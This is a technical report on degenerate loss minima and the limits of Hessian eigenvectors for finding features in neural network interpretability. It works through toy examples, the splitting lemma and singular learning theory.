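# Degenerate minima and the limits of Hessian curvature in neural network interpretability

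## Loss, curvature and what interpretability wants from parameters

A minimum of a neural network's training error is a setting of the parameters where no small change lowers the error. The minimum is degenerate if the error has zero curvature there in at least one direction, as is usually the case in neural networks. Degenerate minima matter for interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, because some researchers hope to identify a network's working parts by studying how the error responds to changes in the parameters. Curvature is the simplest summary of that response, but singular learning theory, the branch of statistics that deals with degenerate minima, gives reasons to think it leaves out a good deal.

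### The loss and its second derivatives

A neural network is a function f(x, θ) of an input x, such as an image or a stretch of text, and a parameter vector θ, which lists the numbers that training can adjust. Most of these are weights, the entries of the matrices that the network applies to its input layer by layer. The loss L(θ) measures how well a given θ does by comparing each prediction with the right answer and summing or averaging the results over a dataset. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi et al., 2025) describes the two usual comparisons: squared error when the target is a number, and cross-entropy when it is a category, such as the next word of a text. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct category.

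Training pushes θ step by step towards lower loss. A local minimum, written θ*, is a setting that no small change improves. All first derivatives of the loss are zero there, so the second derivatives give the first information about the surroundings. They enter through the Taylor series, which rebuilds a function from its derivatives at one point. For a small change δ of the parameters,

L(θ* + δ) = L(θ*) + ½ δᵀHδ + terms of third and higher order in δ.

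H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along parameter i changes as parameter j changes. Dropping everything after the H term gives the quadratic approximation, which is good for short steps provided the H term does not vanish.

A two-parameter example shows what the Hessian's entries mean. The loss L = ½(100w₁² + w₂²) has its minimum at w₁ = w₂ = 0, and its Hessian has 100 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the loss can rise by at most 0.005, w₁ alone can move 0.01 from the minimum, while w₂ alone can move 0.1. In general the distance is √(2ε/h), where ε is the tolerable rise and h is the second derivative, so a parameter can move ten times as far if its second derivative is a hundred times smaller.

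Turning the bowl by 45 degrees gives a Hessian with 50.5 in both diagonal entries and 49.5 in the other two, and the parameters no longer have separate widths. Either one alone can move only about 0.014, but if one rises while the other falls by the same amount, each can move about 0.07. The steep direction, in which both rise together, and the shallow direction, in which one rises and the other falls, are the eigenvectors of the Hessian, the directions it stretches without turning. The stretching factors, still 100 and 1, are its eigenvalues. Every Hessian of a smooth loss has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, so to second order, the loss around the minimum of a network with a million parameters is a sum of a million separate parabolas, each with its own width.

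The rank of the Hessian is the number of its nonzero eigenvalues. If the smaller eigenvalue of the bowl fell from 1 to 0, the rank would fall from 2 to 1 and the bowl would become a trough, at least as far as second derivatives go. Some familiar formulas would then fail. For example, the area of the bowl with loss below ε is 2πε divided by the square root of the product of the eigenvalues, which would now be zero. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, object to standard statistical approximations for neural networks for this reason. They show that in feedforward networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue at every parameter setting that fits the true distribution exactly.

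### The Fisher matrix

The Hessian of a real network is hard to work with. A network with 67 million parameters, which is small by present standards, has a Hessian with about 4.5 quadrillion entries. The Hessian can also have negative eigenvalues if training stopped short of a minimum. *Under the Influence* (2026), an evaluation of methods that trace a model's behaviour to its training data, cites both difficulties as the reason one such method replaces the Hessian with another matrix.

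For a network that outputs probabilities, this substitute is the Fisher matrix. Take an input x from the data, draw a label y from the network's own predicted distribution p(y|x, θ), and compute the gradient of log p(y|x, θ), that is, the vector of its derivatives with respect to all the parameters. Multiply every entry of the gradient by every other to get a matrix (the outer product), and average over inputs and labels:

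F = E[∇log p(y|x, θ) ∇log p(y|x, θ)ᵀ].

If the labels come from the dataset, the same calculation gives a different matrix, the "empirical Fisher", which *Under the Influence* distinguishes from the Fisher.

F is an average of outer products, so it cannot have negative eigenvalues, which removes one difficulty. *Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning* (2017) gives an equivalent form of F as minus the average matrix of second derivatives of log p. This form implies that the Fisher and the Hessian agree exactly at the present parameters if the training loss is replaced with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the network's present predictions to those it would make at changed parameters. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero at the present parameters and never negative elsewhere, so the present parameters minimise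 it, whatever state training has reached.

In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) argue that interpretability should use a loss of this kind for reasons beyond convenience. Networks that people want to understand have often not reached a minimum of their training loss, and two networks with equal training loss can compute different functions, getting different examples wrong. Bushnaq and colleagues define a "behavioural loss" using squared distances between the outputs of a changed network and those of the original on a dataset, and suggest using the divergence for language models.

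The Hessian of the training loss equals the Fisher matrix F only under certain conditions. By the chain rule, this Hessian is the sum of two terms. The first, the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix, combines the first derivatives of the network's outputs with the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) shows that this term equals F for squared error and cross-entropy, because in both cases that curvature does not depend on the label. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) proves the equality for a wider family of output distributions. The second term weights the second derivatives of the outputs by the prediction errors. It vanishes when the errors are zero or average to zero for each input. A language model cannot predict the next word with certainty, so its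 individual errors never vanish, and the Hessian matches F to the extent that the model's probabilities match the true frequencies.

### What interpretability looks for

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes this as reverse engineering in three steps: taking the network apart, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. The geometry of the loss might help with the first step, which has no settled method.

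The obvious parts are the neurons, units that each produce one number (an activation) for every input. Some respond to only one thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Sharkey and colleagues report the same problem with attention heads, which move information between words, and cite signs that some representations span multiple layers. A popular explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts in a layer than the layer has dimensions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still class this as a hypothesis for large language models, partly because polysemantic neurons can also arise when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

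In some parts of a network, there is little reason to expect single coordinates to mean anything. The residual stream of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, is a vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) note in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that rotating this vector, and all the matrices that interact with it to match, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Inside layers that apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, such a rotation would change the result, so the neuron axes have at least a computational role.

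A neuron-by-neuron description of a network would be perfectly accurate. But Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that it would be needlessly long, and that its polysemantic units would not follow the network's real divisions. They want what this report will call a functional basis, a set of directions in activations or parameters that matches the separate computations a network performs.

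Most of the search so far has used activations. The leading method, sparse dictionary learning, looks for a large set of directions, a few of which can be combined to reconstruct the activations at a layer on any given input. It has found many directions with a recognisable meaning, but the reconstruction is lossy. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test on GPT-4 in which replacing the real activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million directions reduced performance to about that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Better dictionaries might narrow that gap, but they would not address a second complaint, that activations are only a mechanism's inputs and outputs, while the mechanism itself lies in the weights and the nonlinear functions between them. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025)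 studies parameters for this reason, and adds that parameters are what training updates.

Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers. Braun and colleagues contend that a single vector in parameter space holds the fact. Changing the parameters along that vector changes the output on inputs that need the fact. Ablating the vector should not affect the output on any other input. Ablating a component means removing it, usually by setting its output or weights to zero, to see what depends on it.

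The ablation test is easy to pass by accident, because two components may push the output in opposite directions, so that removing both changes nothing while removing either one does damage. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore require that unneeded components be removable in any combination, fully or partially. They assume that a network uses different parts on different inputs, since otherwise it would have no separable parts to find, and they acknowledge that their approach depends on accepting that networks beyond toy models have such mechanisms at all. Curvature may not predict the effect of ablation, because setting weights to zero can be a large step in parameter space and the quadratic approximation holds only for small steps.

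Many different sets of components can add up to the same weights, so moving from activations to parameters does not by itself settle which directions to choose. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) narrow the choice in *Weights Read and Write Features* by tying each component to the activation features it reads or writes.

### Many weight settings, one network

A further difficulty is that the weights themselves are partly arbitrary. The standard example comes from attention heads. For each word, the value matrix W_V reads a short vector out of the residual stream. The head mixes these short vectors across words, and the output matrix W_O writes the mixture back. Elhage and colleagues show that the mixing across words acts independently of the two matrices, so that only their product W_O W_V affects the result. Take any invertible matrix C, replace W_V with CW_V and W_O with W_O C⁻¹, and the product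 stays the same:

(W_O C⁻¹)(C W_V) = W_O W_V.

Every such C gives different weights but the same network. If the short vector has 128 entries, C has 128 × 128 = 16,384 entries, so the head's parameters can move in 16,384 independent directions without changing the loss. A transformer has this freedom in every head, whatever the data. Bushnaq and colleagues (2024) treat it as the known case of a wider problem. People can work around the freedom in W_O and W_V by studying their product, but training may leave other freedoms that depend on the data and that nobody has listed, and these would obscure the computation in the same way.

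Replacing the two matrices with single numbers o and v shows how this affects curvature. If the task requires ov = 6 and the loss is ½(ov − 6)², the minima form a curve that includes o = 2, v = 3 and o = 1, v = 6. At the first point, the Hessian has eigenvalues 13 and 0, and the steep eigenvector is (3, 2). At the second, the eigenvalues are 37 and 0, and the steep eigenvector is (6, 1). The rank is correctly 1 at both points, since the task fixes one quantity. But the nonzero eigenvalue and both eigenvectors differ, even though the two networks compute the same thing.

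One proposal for finding a network's functional basis is to read its features from the eigenvectors of the Hessian at the trained parameters. This is difficult because equivalent weights can have different eigenvectors, and because zero eigenvalues don't show whether the loss stays flat further out or starts to rise. Singular learning theory replaces the Hessian's rank with the learning coefficient, another count of what the loss constrains, which also accounts for higher-order terms. Other researchers work out which changes to the weights have no effect, and look for the basis in what remains.

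## The proposal to read features from the Hessian

When a network fits its training data exactly, the Hessian depends only on how the network's outputs respond to changes in the parameters. In 2022 several researchers suggested that the Hessian's eigenvectors might therefore correspond to the network's features, and its eigenvalues to their sizes. If so, researchers could use one standard matrix calculation to count the features and rank them by their effect on the output.

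### The Gram-matrix identity

Take a network with N parameters and a single output, trained on k examples. Write gᵢ for the gradient of the output on input xᵢ with respect to the parameters. Differentiating the loss ½ Σ (f(xᵢ, θ) − yᵢ)² twice gives

H = Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ + Σ (f(xᵢ, θ) − yᵢ) ∇²f(xᵢ, θ).

The second sum is the error term described earlier, which vanishes if every error is zero. With the gradients as the columns of an N × k matrix G, what remains is

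H = GGᵀ.

Other conventions for the loss only multiply the Hessian by a constant. For example, leaving out the ½ doubles it, and averaging over the k examples divides it by k.

GGᵀ is a Gram matrix, which means its entries are inner products, in this case of the rows of G. Row j lists how strongly parameter j affects the output on each example, so two parameters have a large Hessian entry if they strongly affect the same examples. The reverse product GᵀG compares examples instead of parameters. Theorists call it the empirical neural tangent kernel and use it to model training. The two products have the same nonzero eigenvalues, and multiplying by Gᵀ turns an eigenvector of the Hessian into an eigenvector of the kernel.

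The identity also explains where zero eigenvalues come from. For a change of parameters v,

vᵀHv = Σ (gᵢ · v)²,

which is zero only if v is perpendicular to every gradient. If k is smaller than N and the gradients are linearly independent, this leaves N − k zero eigenvalues. Each gradient that is a linear combination of the others adds one more.

The Hessian can have a great many zero eigenvalues. Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021), in *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, derived its rank for linear networks, which multiply weight matrices with no nonlinear function in between. A linear network with 64 inputs, hidden layers of 50, 20, 20 and 20 units, and 10 outputs has 5,200 parameters, but by their formula its Hessian has rank 640 at zero error. This is because its matrices multiply out to a single 10 × 64 matrix, and the data can only constrain those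 640 entries. In nonlinear networks, Singh and colleagues found many eigenvalues that were tiny but not exactly zero, so counting features in practice requires a threshold.

### From flat minima to features

In *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* (2022), Vivek Hebbar used the identity to explain why some minima are flatter than others. For networks with more parameters than training examples, the solution set normally has N − k dimensions, and it can only have more if the gradients are linearly dependent. Hebbar attributed this dependence to networks discarding information. If a layer produces the same activations for several inputs, all later layers treat those inputs alike, so their gradients can differ only in the parameters before that layer. With enough such inputs and few enough earlier parameters, some of the gradients must be linearly dependent.

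Hebbar expected training to favour larger solution sets, but in experiments with about 20 parameters and 4 training examples, the dimension of the solution set was a poor predictor of which solution training found. A commenter also objected that dependent gradients might only mean redundant data. For example, two copies of the same training example have identical gradients even if the network has discarded nothing.

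Three months later, Callum McDougall, Avery and Lucius Bushnaq interpreted the identity in terms closer to interpretability. They started from the rows of G, which are functions of the input. For the model f = θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂cos x, these functions are 1, x and cos x, which a person would also name when describing the model. An eigenvector of the Hessian combines such functions into a new one. Combinations from different eigenvectors are orthogonal, meaning their product sums to zero over the dataset, and each eigenvalue is the squared size of its combination. McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq therefore treated the eigenvectors as the network's independent features. They limited the claim to the range where the quadratic approximation holds, and called it a hint about where to look. For deep networks, they planned to orthogonalise the activations one layer at a time.

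In a deep network, the derivative of the output with respect to a weight is the activation that the weight multiplies times the sensitivity of the output to the unit that the weight feeds. The Hessian therefore reflects both, which is probably the proposal's main attraction. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the directions in which activations vary most, can rank a large activation highly even if later layers do not use it. Such an activation contributes nothing to the Hessian.

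A model with two parameters and three training examples shows the method at work. It predicts the price of a toy as θ₁ × red + θ₂ × round, where "red" and "round" are 1 if the toy has the property and 0 otherwise. A red ball costs 5, a red brick 2 and a green ball 3, so θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = 3 fit the data exactly. The gradients are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their Hessian has 2 in both diagonal entries and 1 in the other two, which gives these eigenvectors:

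| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue | Feature | Red ball | Red brick | Green ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | red + round | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | red − round | 0 | 1 | −1 |

If the red brick and the green ball were replaced with two blue bricks, the red objects in the data would be exactly the round ones. The eigenvalues would be 2 and 0, and raising θ₁ while lowering θ₂ by the same amount would not change any prediction.

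So the rank gives the correct number of independent features, two in the first dataset and one in the second. The eigenvectors are less satisfactory because they are the sum and difference of red and round, the features the model uses. They would be red and round if no toy had both properties and one property were more common than the other, as with two red bricks and one green ball.

### Tests against known features

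The best evidence for the proposal comes from the kernel GᵀG, whose eigenvectors assign a number to each input. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) compared the top eigenvectors with features known in advance. One test used a small network trained to add two numbers modulo 29, a task such networks are known to solve with sine and cosine waves. Two blocks of 56 eigenvectors had eigenvalues that stood apart from the rest. The first block almost exactly spanned the waves in the two separate inputs, and the second spanned those in their sum and difference. For the waves in the sum, the overlap was 26.5 out of a possible 28, compared with 1.8 for random vectors.

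The way the network encodes its inputs makes the first block match the waves even before training, so only the second block's match is evidence of learning. The second block's match with the waves in the sum grew fastest at about the time the network began to get unseen examples right. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports similar waves in a different network trained on addition modulo 97. Those waves kept sharpening after the network had fitted its training data.

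Lin also tested Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, on 1,024 short passages from simple stories. The features were 14 grammatical properties of the word the model predicted next, such as being a noun. Lin scored each direction by the chance that it ranked a random example with the property above a random example without it. For 13 of the 14 properties, the best eigenvector scored higher than the best PCA direction from the same number of candidates. The eigenvectors scored 0.994 for nouns and 0.799 for plurals, while the PCA directions scored 0.964 and 0.718. Lin acknowledges that these are only correlations, since she did not test whether intervening on an eigenvector changes the model's behaviour.

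### Objections and replies

Spencer Becker-Kahn examined the mathematics of both posts in September 2022. One problem was that the identity does not hold at every local minimum. The gradient of the loss can vanish because the errors on different examples cancel out, and the second term of the Hessian may then be nonzero. Hebbar conceded that the argument could fail at such minima, but maintained that the Hessian and G have the same rank wherever a network reaches zero squared error. A language model never reaches zero error on its training data, but the behavioural loss of Bushnaq and colleagues is zero at the trained parameters by construction.

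Becker-Kahn also warned against inferring the size of the solution set from the rank, since the loss can still change along a direction whose eigenvalue is zero. With losses other than squared error, the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs also enters the identity between G and Gᵀ. The reply was that this only gives some outputs more weight than others, and Becker-Kahn agreed that it mattered less than it had first seemed.

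The two sides had more trouble agreeing on what a feature is. Becker-Kahn suspected that McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq were just defining features as the entries of G. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes a similar split in the wider literature. In interpretability, features correspond to concepts that people can understand but are seldom defined precisely, while deep learning theory defines them precisely, through the gradients of the outputs, but in a way that is hard to interpret. The reply to Becker-Kahn was that a feature is the activation of some neurons as a function of the input, and that, for small parameter changes, G describes the network as one large linear layer acting on such features. This argument makes a link between G and features plausible but doesn't prove it, so the proposal depends on tests like Lin's.

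Becker-Kahn's broadest criticism was that the argument used no facts about neural networks. The same few lines of calculus apply to any smooth function with parameters, so they seemed unlikely to reveal much about networks in particular. Hebbar answered that the original post contained one claim specific to networks, about a kind of degeneracy in ReLU networks. But Hebbar no longer believed the exact claim was relevant to practical networks, and thought the post as a whole had not held up well.

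The pseudonymous writer tailcalled lost interest in the Hessian for another reason, given in *Why I stopped being into basin broadness*. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs only measure how far the outputs are from the right answers. The important part is G, which describes how the outputs depend on the weights, so researchers may as well study G directly. This counts against using the breadth of minima to explain why networks generalise, but it does little to weaken the proposal about features, which already uses G.

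tailcalled also noticed a gap that affects G itself. An attention layer can fix so firmly on one word that small changes to its weights have no effect. The corresponding derivatives are then close to zero, even though the layer may be doing important work. A commenter who favoured singular learning theory replied that the breadth of minima does matter, but that second derivatives are the wrong way to measure it.

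### Rescaling the parameters

Two other difficulties would remain even if no minimum were degenerate. One is that rescaling the parameters can change the eigenvectors without changing the function, as with the loss ½(ov − 6)². Dinh and colleagues showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that the same happens in ReLU networks. Multiplying the weights into a hidden layer by a positive number α and dividing the weights out of it by α leaves the output unchanged. But the Hessian H becomes DHD, where D is a diagonal matrix with entries 1/α for the first set of weights and α for the second. By choosing α, Dinh and colleagues could make the largest eigenvalue as large as they liked.

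In the toy-price model, suppose that an earlier layer supplies the signal for red. If this signal becomes ten times as strong and θ₁ ten times as small, the predicted prices stay the same, but the Hessian for the two output weights changes. It now has 200 and 2 on the diagonal and 10 elsewhere. Its eigenvectors corresponded to the sum and the difference of red and round before the rescaling, and now correspond to almost pure red and to round minus about half of red.

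*Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) counters that rescaling changes gradients too, so the same argument would count against training networks by gradient descent. This is a fair defence of using the Hessian to study training, which takes place in particular coordinates, but it is less convincing when the Hessian is used to work out what a finished network computes, because the rescaled network computes the same thing.

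Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, trace the coordinate dependence of the Hessian H's eigenvalues to an unstated choice of metric, the rule for measuring lengths in parameter space. The usual calculation assumes the Euclidean metric in whatever coordinates are in use. If one instead writes the metric as a matrix M and transforms it with the coordinates, the eigenvalues of M⁻¹H at a minimum stay the same.

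This solves the problem for changes of coordinates, but the rescaling of Dinh and colleagues is a symmetry. It moves the network to a different point in the same coordinates, and Kristiadi and colleagues leave symmetries to future work. Someone also has to choose the metric. The Fisher matrix is a natural candidate because it measures a change of parameters by its effect on the predictions, but in networks with more parameters than they need it has zero eigenvalues, so it is not a valid metric. Even with those directions set aside, the Fisher matrix would not help where it equals the Hessian, because every remaining eigenvalue of the Hessian relative to it would be 1 and no direction would stand out.

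### More features than dimensions

The other difficulty is that the Hessian's eigenvectors are perpendicular, and a space with d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions. If superposition occurs, a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so perpendicular directions in the layer cannot match the concepts one to one.

Suppose a layer with two units represents three concepts as arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart, and each of three inputs contains one concept. The Hessian for the two weights that read from this layer is then 1.5 times the identity matrix. Every direction is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue, so the directions of the three concepts can't be recovered from the Hessian. Sparse dictionary learning has a better chance of finding them because it uses the fact that each input contains only one concept.

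Features have more dimensions available in parameter space than in activation space. A matrix that connects 100 units to 100 others has 10,000 weights. Gradients also overlap less than activations do, because the overlap between two gradients is the overlap between their incoming activations times the overlap between their outgoing sensitivities. If both are 0.1, the gradients overlap by only 0.01.

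But even a small overlap can mix features of similar size. Two features of size 1 with an overlap of 0.01 produce eigenvalues of 1.01 and 0.99, and the eigenvectors are again the sum and the difference of the features. *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization* (2026) describes a related problem during training, where the leading eigenvectors span a fairly stable space but may individually rotate within it or swap places.

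Lin's arithmetic results are also about spaces. The 56 eigenvectors in a block together span the right waves, but no single eigenvector has to match a single wave. In Gemma, Lin did match single eigenvectors to single features, but picked the best of 450 candidates for each, choosing on half of the passages and scoring on the other half. So far, the eigenvectors have been better for locating a group of features than for distinguishing the features within it.

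## What a zero eigenvalue can mean

As Becker-Kahn warned, the loss can change along a direction whose eigenvalue is zero. It may rise too slowly to affect the second derivatives, or it may stay constant only along a curve that bends away from the eigenvector's direction. Four two-parameter losses show the main possibilities.

### Four losses with two parameters

The simplest case is L(x, y) = x², which does not depend on y. At the origin, the Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 0. The solution set is the line x = 0, and y is a free direction because it can take any value without changing the loss. Here the Hessian describes the loss completely.

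The loss L = x² + y⁴ has the same Hessian at the origin as before, because the second derivative of y⁴ is 12y², which is zero at y = 0. But the solution set is now a single point, and y is a higher-order direction. If the loss is allowed to rise by at most 0.0001, x alone can move by 0.01 and y alone by 0.1, so y is still constrained, though less tightly than x.

A network's loss can contain a fourth power if the output depends on a weight y only through y². The derivative of y² is 2y, so the output has no first-order response to y at y = 0 but gains one once y moves. Bushnaq and colleagues (2024) draw a related distinction. If some combination of a layer's activations is zero on every input, the weights applied to it can change without affecting the loss, because they always multiply zero. If the output is merely insensitive to some combination of units at the current parameters, higher-order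 terms can still raise the loss.

The third loss, L = (ab)², comes from a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, and should always output zero. At a = b = 0 every second derivative is zero, so both eigenvalues are zero. Changing one weight while the other stays at zero leaves the loss at zero, but if both change by t, the loss becomes t⁴. The solution set is the two axes, which cross at the origin.

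No linear basis can describe the free directions at the crossing. The directions in which the Hessian is zero always form a subspace, so the sum of any two is another. The free directions do not form a subspace, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) are free but their sum, (1, 1), is not. If we turn the axes by setting a = p + q and b = p − q, the loss becomes (p² − q²)², and neither p nor q is free even on its own.

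Muta and Imaizumi (2026) study a larger example of such a crossing in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*. Their linear network has 3 inputs, 2 hidden units, 10 outputs and 26 weights, and its task needs only one hidden unit. The spare unit contributes nothing if its incoming weights, its outgoing weights or both sets are zero. The network computes the same function at the three settings they choose, but the Hessian has rank 14 with only the incoming weights at zero, 21 with only the outgoing weights at zero, and 12 with both at zero. When both sets are zero, all 13 weights of the spare unit have zero curvature, but moving one incoming and one outgoing weight by t each raises the loss in proportion to t⁴.

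The last loss, L = (1 − ab)², comes from the same two-weight network when the output should equal the input. At a = b = 1 the Hessian has eigenvalue 4 along (1, 1) and eigenvalue 0 along (1, −1). The loss stays at zero if the weights move along the curve ab = 1. Moving in a straight line to (1 + t, 1 − t) instead gives the product 1 − t² and the loss t⁴, which makes (1, −1) look like another higher-order direction, but the loss rises only because the curve bends away from the line. If a rises to 1.1, b must fall to about 0.909 to stay on the curve, while the line takes it to 0.9.

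### Distance to the nearest solution

Three of the four losses rise as t⁴ along a straight line with zero curvature. They differ in how far such a step takes the parameters from the nearest solution:

| Loss and minimum | Eigenvalues | Solution set nearby | Step | Loss after step | Distance to nearest solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² at (0, 0) | 2, 0 | a line | (0, t) | 0 | 0 |
| x² + y⁴ at (0, 0) | 2, 0 | one point | (0, t) | t⁴ | t |
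| (ab)² at (0, 0) | 0, 0 | two crossing lines | (t, t) | t⁴ | t |
| (1 − ab)² at (1, 1) | 4, 0 | a curve | (t, −t) | t⁴ | about 0.7t² |

In the bent valley, the squared distance to the nearest solution is about t⁴/2. Multiplying it by 2, half the curvature of 4, gives t⁴, the actual loss. So the usual quadratic formula works here if one measures the step from the nearest solution and not from the starting point. The formula fails for x² + y⁴ and for the crossing, because the loss divided by the squared distance is t², which shrinks to zero near the minimum.

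Rebjock and Boumal (2023), in *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima*, prove that this test identifies the well-behaved cases in general. The gradient stays zero along a smooth solution set, so every direction along the set has zero curvature. In the best case, no other direction has zero curvature. Mathematicians call this the Morse–Bott property. Rebjock and Boumal show that, for losses with continuous second derivatives, this property holds exactly when the loss near the minimum is at least some positive constant times the squared distance to the solution set.

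For squared error, the Morse–Bott property holds near a solution with zero error if G, the matrix of output gradients, has the same rank at all nearby parameter settings. For the two-weight network, G is the single column (b, a). It has rank 1 everywhere on the curve ab = 1, but on the cross ab = 0 its rank falls from 1 on the arms to 0 at the centre. So the task determines whether the network has a harmless degeneracy or a crossing.

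*A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) shows that, for the models it studies, the rank stays at its maximum over the whole solution set for almost every set of outputs the model can produce. For the two-weight network, zero is the only exception. However, the exceptions can include the tasks that leave part of a network unused. In Muta and Imaizumi's example, almost every task the network can perform needs both hidden units, but the chosen task does not, so one unit is spare.

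Another approach is to measure how slowly the loss rises. *Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) assigns a direction the order k if the loss along it rises as t²ᵏ, where t is the distance from the minimum, so a quadratic direction has order 1 and a quartic one has order 2. The Fisher matrix at the minimum cannot distinguish the orders above 1 because its value is zero along all such directions. At a distance t from the minimum, its value along the direction is proportional to t²ᵏ⁻², so one can recover k from first derivatives at nearby points.

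With a careless version of this measurement, one would mistake the bent valley's (1, −1) direction for a true quartic direction, because the Fisher value along it also shrinks as t². Shirodkar avoids this mistake by considering only directions that cross the solution set, not those that run along it. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) points out that even correct orders are not enough, because one also has to know whether the parts of the solution set cross.

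### The splitting lemma

A theorem usually credited to the mathematician René Thom, the splitting lemma, separates what the Hessian describes from what it misses. Suppose that a loss with d parameters has a minimum with value zero, and that its Hessian there has rank r. In the version proved by Muta and Imaizumi, the loss must have three continuous derivatives, which rules out points where a ReLU network has a kink. The lemma then provides new coordinates u₁, …, uᵣ and v₁, …, v₍d₋r₎ near the minimum in which

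L = u₁² + … + uᵣ² + R(v).

The remainder R is never negative, and its value, first derivatives and second derivatives are all zero at the minimum. So the Hessian gives the number of squares, and any further constraint on the parameters is in R. For x² the remainder is zero, and for x² + y⁴ it is y⁴. At the crossing there are no squares, so the remainder is the whole loss.

The proof shows where the new coordinates come from:

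1. Rotate the parameters so that u contains the directions with positive curvature and v those with zero curvature.
2. For each value of v near the minimum, find the u at which the slope of the loss in the u directions is zero. Call it σ(v). Because the curvature in these directions is positive, σ(v) exists and varies smoothly with v. It traces the floor of the valley.
3. Measure u from σ(v) instead of from zero. The loss then has no linear term in u, and R(v) is the height of the valley floor at v.
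4. Rescale u so that the rest of the loss becomes an exact sum of squares.

Only the rotation is always linear. The valley floor may bend, so the zero point for u has to move with v. The valley may also be steeper in some places than others, so the rescaling has to vary too.

Both happen in the bent valley. Writing a = 1 + p + q and b = 1 + p − q puts the steep direction along p and the flat one along q, and the loss becomes

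L = (1 − (1 + p)² + q²)².

At p = 0 the loss is q⁴. But the valley floor is at p = √(1 + q²) − 1, which is about q²/2 for small q, and the loss there is exactly zero. The remainder is therefore zero, and the quartic term came from measuring along the straight line p = 0 instead of the curved valley floor. After the rescaling, the new coordinate is u = 1 − ab, so the loss is u², as in the first example.

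In other cases the loss does rise along the valley floor, but a straight line along the flat eigenvector gives the wrong order for that rise. Near the origin, the loss (x − y²)² + y⁶ rises as y⁴ along the flat eigenvector, where x = 0, but only as y⁶ along the valley floor, where x = y². Measuring how strongly the data constrain y therefore requires letting x adjust as y changes.

### Minimally singular minima

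Murfet and colleagues use the term "minimally singular" for the case in which suitable local coordinates turn the loss into

L = c₁w₁² + … + cₘwₘ²,

with positive coefficients and fewer squares than there are parameters. In the terms of the splitting lemma, the remainder is zero throughout some neighbourhood of the minimum. The solution set is then smooth, and its dimension is the number of parameters minus the number of squares. The Hessian's rank correctly counts the constraints that the data place on the parameters. Both x² and the bent valley have minimally singular minima, while x² + y⁴ and the crossing do not. Murfet and colleagues warn that neural networks do not have this form in general.

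If symmetries were the only source of degeneracy, a network's minima would often be minimally singular. In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), host Daniel Filan suggested that in that case one might factor out the symmetries and study the remaining directions in the usual way. He added that networks also have non-generic symmetries, and Murfet agreed.

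In the two-weight network, rescaling one weight against the other moves the weights along the curve ab = 1, which accounts for all the freedom there. At the centre of the cross, both weights are zero and rescaling leaves them unchanged, so it cannot explain why either weight is free to move.

### Singular minima, bent valleys and large steps

The Hessian can therefore be misleading for three reasons. The minimum may be more degenerate than minimally singular, often because the solution set is singular, for example where two branches cross. The solution set may be smooth but curved. A step may also be too large for any approximation based on derivatives at the minimum to be accurate.

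Singular learning theory is mainly useful for the first problem, though its formal scope is wider. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) call a model singular if different parameters can give the same predictions or if its Fisher matrix has a zero eigenvalue anywhere. This definition includes models with bent valleys. But they also prove that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves the learning coefficient unchanged. Straightening a valley therefore doesn't affect the coefficient, which is half the Hessian's rank at a minimally singular minimum.

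All three problems can affect ablation. A crossing can hide a pair of components that back each other up. Suppose a network's output should be 1 and is a + b − ab, with a = b = 1. The loss is ((1 − a)(1 − b))², which is the same crossing centred at (1, 1). Setting either weight to zero leaves the loss at 0, but setting both to zero raises it to 1. The Hessian is zero, so the quadratic approximation predicts no increase in any of these cases. Removing the components one at a time would not reveal the problem, but it would show up under Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues' requirement that unneeded components be removable in any combination.

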